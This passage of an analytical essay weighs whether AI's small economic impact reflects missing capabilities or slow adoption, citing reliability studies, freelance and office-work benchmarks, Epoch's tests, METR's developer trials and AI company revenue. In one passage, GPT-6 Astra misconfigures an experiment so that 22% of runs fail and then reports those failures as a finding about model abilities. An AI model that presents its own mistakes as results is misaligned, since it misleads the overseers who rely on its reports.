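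The founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, similarly argue that internet text was enough to teach models language but not to make them reliable agents on long tasks. One of them, Ege Erdil, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the problem is predicting text at all, and that planning requires a world model, which predicts how an action will change the world.

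Mathematics is the best evidence against a strong version of Sutskever's analogy. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) points out that an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of mathematics' most famous open questions, in 88 hours. Nobody could have drilled the system on the answer, because the problem was unsolved. But a system can check a proof and try again if it fails, so this success is only modest evidence about work in which feedback is slow and ambiguous.

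### Reliability

Suppose a job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes the job with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. Two systems that score almost the same on a test of single steps could therefore differ greatly in value to an employer.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody fixes them. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and its success rate over 100 steps rises to 90%. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly suggests that an AI could split a tax return into small parts for another AI to check. Checking helps less when the checker shares the agent's misunderstanding, or when the mistake is a payment that has already gone out.

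Narayanan and Kapoor favour the diffusion explanation, but they have also studied reliability carefully. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), they worked with Stephan Rabanser and other colleagues to test 14 models on two agent benchmarks. They measured whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, copes with small changes such as a reworded instruction, recognises when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids severe errors. Reliability had improved only slightly, while average accuracy had risen much more, so they agree on this point with those who blame missing capabilities.

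Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, describes a related problem as jagged intelligence. Models that reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad have still made elementary mistakes when a simple question was worded differently. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long stressed hallucination, in which a model confidently states invented facts, and argues that more training data alone won't fix it.

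Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, made several of these complaints in an October 2025 interview with Patel. He expected a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them, because agents lacked continual learning, couldn't use computers well enough and weren't intelligent enough. At Tesla, he had learned that each additional nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the last. Coding agents had also been little help with his latest project, whose code was unlike most of their training data.

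Karpathy wrote in January 2026 that he had gone from coding about 80% manually in November to 80% with agents in December. In February he said that coding agents basically started working in December.

### Agents improved anyway

No known breakthrough in continual learning or generalization preceded Karpathy's reversal, which makes it awkward for everyone who had named a missing ability. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) attribute the major gains of the preceding months to more computing power for reinforcement learning, the approach Dwarkesh Patel had criticised in December. Progress also surprised forecasters. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January forecast of the year's software time horizon already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

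Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that models were "hobbled", and that tools, longer memory and time to think would let them use abilities they already had. Coding agents fit this account fairly well, although their underlying models were also improving.

The improvement most weakens the claim that AI must learn on the job before it can do long and valuable work, since it evidently doesn't have to in programming and mathematics. It also weakens the argument that compounding errors limit how long a task AI can complete and, at least for code, Karpathy's estimate of a decade. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030, because AI research has many of the checkable goals that made mathematics tractable for AI.

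Patel's narrower claim has held up better. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Agents have improved most at work with written records, checkable results and unlimited practice, roughly where Patel, Chollet and Sutskever would expect a skilled but inefficient learner to do well. The reliability findings have also held up, though the models Rabanser and colleagues tested are now several releases old.

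One of Patel's arguments, however, is circular. In December 2025 he took AI companies' revenues, which were small compared with knowledge workers' wages, as proof that their models lacked important abilities. Slow diffusion would also keep those revenues small. His failed attempts to train an AI editor are better evidence of missing abilities, because he was willing to reorganise his work around the technology and had spent a hundred hours on it.

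## What happens when AI is tried on real work?

Patel's podcast is a single case, but others have tested AI on real jobs more systematically. These tests bypass procurement offices and sceptical managers, so if a system fails, it probably lacks an ability the job requires.

Timing is also evidence. Organisations take years to reorganise, so if use rises sharply within a few months of a better model arriving, limited capability had probably been holding it back. Both inferences can be wrong. A tester may give the system poor tools, and sales may rise because of lower prices or better marketing.

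### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the whole deliverable, such as a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five product animations. Evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's work and judge whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The score is the share of projects that pass. The freelancers reported spending 29 hours on an average project, and clients paid about $600 (Brand and Burnham, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, 2026).

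The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had passed 41.3%, about twice the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The first agents had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software, which caused some of the early failures. But the testers had extended the limit and added software before they evaluated Claude Opus 4.5, which passed only 4%, so better models probably account for most of the rise.

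In the 2025 tests, about 46% of the failures involved poor-quality work, 36% incomplete deliverables, 18% corrupt or empty files, and 15% inconsistencies, such as a house that changed appearance between views. Some projects failed in more than one way. Fable 5.2 still fails on 58.7% of the projects. File errors should be easier to eliminate than poor design, so poor quality probably accounts for a larger share of the remaining failures than it did in 2025.

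A client can save money with an AI system that fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose the client has 100 projects. A freelancer would charge $600 for each, and an AI attempt costs $80, mostly for the client's time checking it. The client tries AI first and hires a freelancer whenever it fails.

| AI success rate | AI attempts and checking | Freelancers for the failures | Total | Compared with freelancers only |
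| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | $8,000 | $58,500 | $66,500 | 11% more |
| 41.3% | $8,000 | $35,220 | $43,220 | 28% less |

The client breaks even at a success rate of about 13%, which the best agents passed during 2026. Under these assumptions, using AI would have lost the client money in January but saved money by November. Clients who still ignored it after that would be an example of slow diffusion.

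The index leans towards design, video and animation, where models have been weak, because its designers chose projects whose output people could judge by looking or listening. It therefore doesn't represent office work in general. A firm with a different mix of work would get different results, as in Gans's model.

### Epoch AI's explanation of the gap

In *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts* (2025), Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain argued that researchers didn't design most benchmarks to predict economic impact. The researchers wanted to compare models cheaply, so they chose simple tasks that the models of the day could nearly do. In 2016, language model researchers mostly didn't think of their systems as doing economically useful work, and few expected progress to make such simple tests obsolete so soon.

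Developers have since built benchmarks that are meant to resemble paid work. Brand and Burnham compared three of them for Epoch in February 2026:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 480, from investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 240 freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
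| Material supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs | Only what the task needs |
| Grading | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's | An AI model checks the answer against a list of facts | Experts compare the AI's work with a freelancer's |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The GDPval score combines wins (60%) and ties (14%). APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, but models did much worse on it than on GDPval, so length can't be the only thing that makes a task hard. In APEX-Agents, models have to find what they need among duplicate files and other clients' half-finished projects. But its designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so the low score may exaggerate how much ordinary office clutter matters.

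In all three benchmarks, an agent receives one set of instructions and submits one answer. It can't ask what the client meant or get comments on a draft. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as scores rise, but because of these limits, they don't think even a perfect score would mean that AI could take over whole jobs. They expect professionals to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

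Ho described a less formal test on his own job in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). He thought benchmarks favoured clean tasks because developers need to grade them quickly and automatically. He instead chose three tasks that people at Epoch had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an AI agent to do each, and asked whether he would use the result.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Ho's odds of success by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
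| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild the interactive website for an economic model | The site worked, but many of its predictions were wrong and features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with so many small errors that Ho would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | One agent copied the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

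The article is the best evidence here of a missing capability. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments, the kind of help a human writer gets, and the model fixed some problems but created new ones. The publishing task takes Ho about two hours and is mostly tedious, but he had to watch the agent closely. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

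Ho doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do all three tasks. If Claude became better than Epoch's staff at preparing podcast questions, for instance, the staff would still have to ask good follow-ups during the recording. He suspects people underestimate how many such bottlenecks a job has, because they notice each one only after AI has removed the one before.

In October, Epoch ran a larger version of this test, giving six models 11 tasks that included graphic design, short research reports and interactive data tools (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new hire. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

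The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. This kind of mistake is serious because a supervisor would have to examine the experiment itself to notice it.

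In November, Epoch ran its tests on two newer models that had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested, including these two, met the employee standard. Ho's low odds for the end of 2026 therefore look about right, although Epoch's later tasks are not exactly the same as his three.

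Hong and colleagues lean towards missing capabilities as the reason for AI's small economic impact so far. Somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes in work that meets 65% of the requirements, and Epoch would have rejected such work or sent it back if a person had submitted it. Hong and colleagues expect much more impact as AI reaches the human standard on more tasks. Fable 5.1 had already reached it on one task, usually producing an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so the researchers dropped that task from the test. Epoch now partly automates it in its daily work. Other employers would probably take longer to do the same, because Epoch is a small organisation full of people who study AI.

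The Epoch test is harsh in one respect, because people rarely have to meet every requirement on the first attempt without asking questions. The 65% also excludes the chart task, which AI can do.

Epoch's writers differ in how much weight they put on capabilities. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued, in an essay summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), that most of AI's value will come from automating tasks across the economy rather than from speeding up research. That could take years or decades as one organisation after another adopts AI. Their argument is compatible with Hong and colleagues' explanation, since AI could fall short of the human standard today and still spread slowly after reaching it.

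### Does messy work only delay the gains?

Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) calls the difference between benchmark performance and real use a "messiness tax". It suggests that a model that handles eight-hour tasks on a benchmark might handle tasks a tenth as long in practice, and that this fraction might stay the same as models improve.

Ho cites a finding that METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that an agent does by looking at a screen and clicking than for software tasks. Both horizons were doubling roughly twice a year, so a constant gap between them amounts to a fixed delay. Multiplying a horizon by 40 to 100 takes between 5.3 and 6.6 doublings, which would put computer use about three years behind software. That would look a lot like slow diffusion, because the impact would arrive a few years after the impressive test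 score, but more staff training wouldn't shorten the delay.

Some evidence suggests that the tax isn't constant. Naam finds that between June and October 2026, the length of task OpenAI's models handled in the company's own research grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Four months is a short period, but if the pattern continues, benchmark trends will increasingly overstate what models can do at work.

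### METR's trial with programmers

The best-known experiment on AI and productivity is now mainly of historical interest. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one, and the AI was usually Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

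The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

These programmers already had the tool and chose when to use it, so a lack of access can't explain the result. The models of early 2025 were often not good enough to help experts on code they knew well. But many of the programmers were new to Cursor, and more practice might have helped. Their mistaken belief remains more relevant than the slowdown itself, because it is a reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them, including the one OpenAI cites.

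METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and described its problems the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. With AI, programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and does nothing for the rest. The true saving is 20%. If the programmer withholds three of the four tasks that AI helps with, the measured saving is only 7%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50,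 which may have changed who took part.

The refusals show that programmers had come to value AI highly. The refusals are weaker evidence that AI made programmers faster, because the original participants had liked a tool that slowed them down.

### Coding agents and AI company revenue

In the months after Karpathy's switch to coding agents, AI companies' sales rose sharply. The companies usually report run-rate revenue, which is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). It passed $30 billion in early April 2026 and $47 billion in May.

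Ninefold growth in a year means revenue multiplies by an average of about 1.7 each quarter. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI grew more steadily. Its run rate was $13 billion in August 2025. In the spring of 2026 it was bringing in $2 billion a month, as reported in Peers's *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, for a run rate of about $24 billion. By August 2026 its run rate was over $40 billion.

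Customers can't have reorganised much in one quarter, so Anthropic's acceleration is good evidence that capability had been limiting the use of AI in programming. In February, Anthropic said Claude Code's annualised revenue had more than doubled since the start of the year to over $2.5 billion. But some of the growth may come from larger bills rather than new users, because an agent that works for an hour uses far more computation than a chatbot answering a question. Some customers may also have switched from competitors, though OpenAI's revenue was growing at the same time.

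AI is also unusually easy to adopt in programming. A programmer can install an agent in minutes and test its work right away, and even large companies adopt agents only months later. An equally large improvement in medical AI might take much longer to show up in sales.

These figures also affect Patel's argument from revenue. In December 2025, he put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below the wages of knowledge workers, meaning that wages were about 10,000 times as large. With $30 trillion a year as a round figure for those wages, the comparison comes out as follows:

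| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined | Wages divided by revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | $9bn | At least $13bn (August figure) | At least $22bn | At most about 1,360 |
| Latest figures | $47bn (May 2026) | $40bn (August 2026) | $87bn | About 345 |

The gap was therefore closer to three orders of magnitude when Patel wrote, and it is now about two and a half. At $22 billion of revenue, a gap of four orders would require wages of $220 trillion, more than the world's annual output. Patel was right that the gap was huge, and it still is, since $87 billion is about 0.3% of $30 trillion. But it shrank by a factor of about four in well under a year.

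AI revenue would probably stay below wages even if AI could do all of this work. If a model does a $100 task for $2 of computation, competition between AI companies should push the price towards $2. The customer would then save about $98, which would not count as AI revenue.

Revenue can also overstate what customers gain. A company that spends $1 million on coding agents might produce $3 million of extra software or none at all, and Anthropic would receive the same $1 million. Revenue measures what customers are willing to pay, not how much they produce per hour of work. In METR's first trial, programmers believed AI made them 20% faster when it was slowing them down, and customers with the same mistaken belief may renew their subscriptions. Repeat purchases are better evidence than first ones, because customers have had time to see results, but a run rate combines the two. Muppidi's *The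 Math Behind Anthropic’s Mad Revenue Growth* also reports scrutiny of how both companies calculate their figures.

The same problem arises inside the AI companies. OpenAI's researchers can use its models without a long procurement process. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that their use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. Their research output has surely not doubled every month. Some of the extra use may go to experiments that weren't worth running when a person had to write the code, and we can't tell from usage or revenue how much those experiments are worth.
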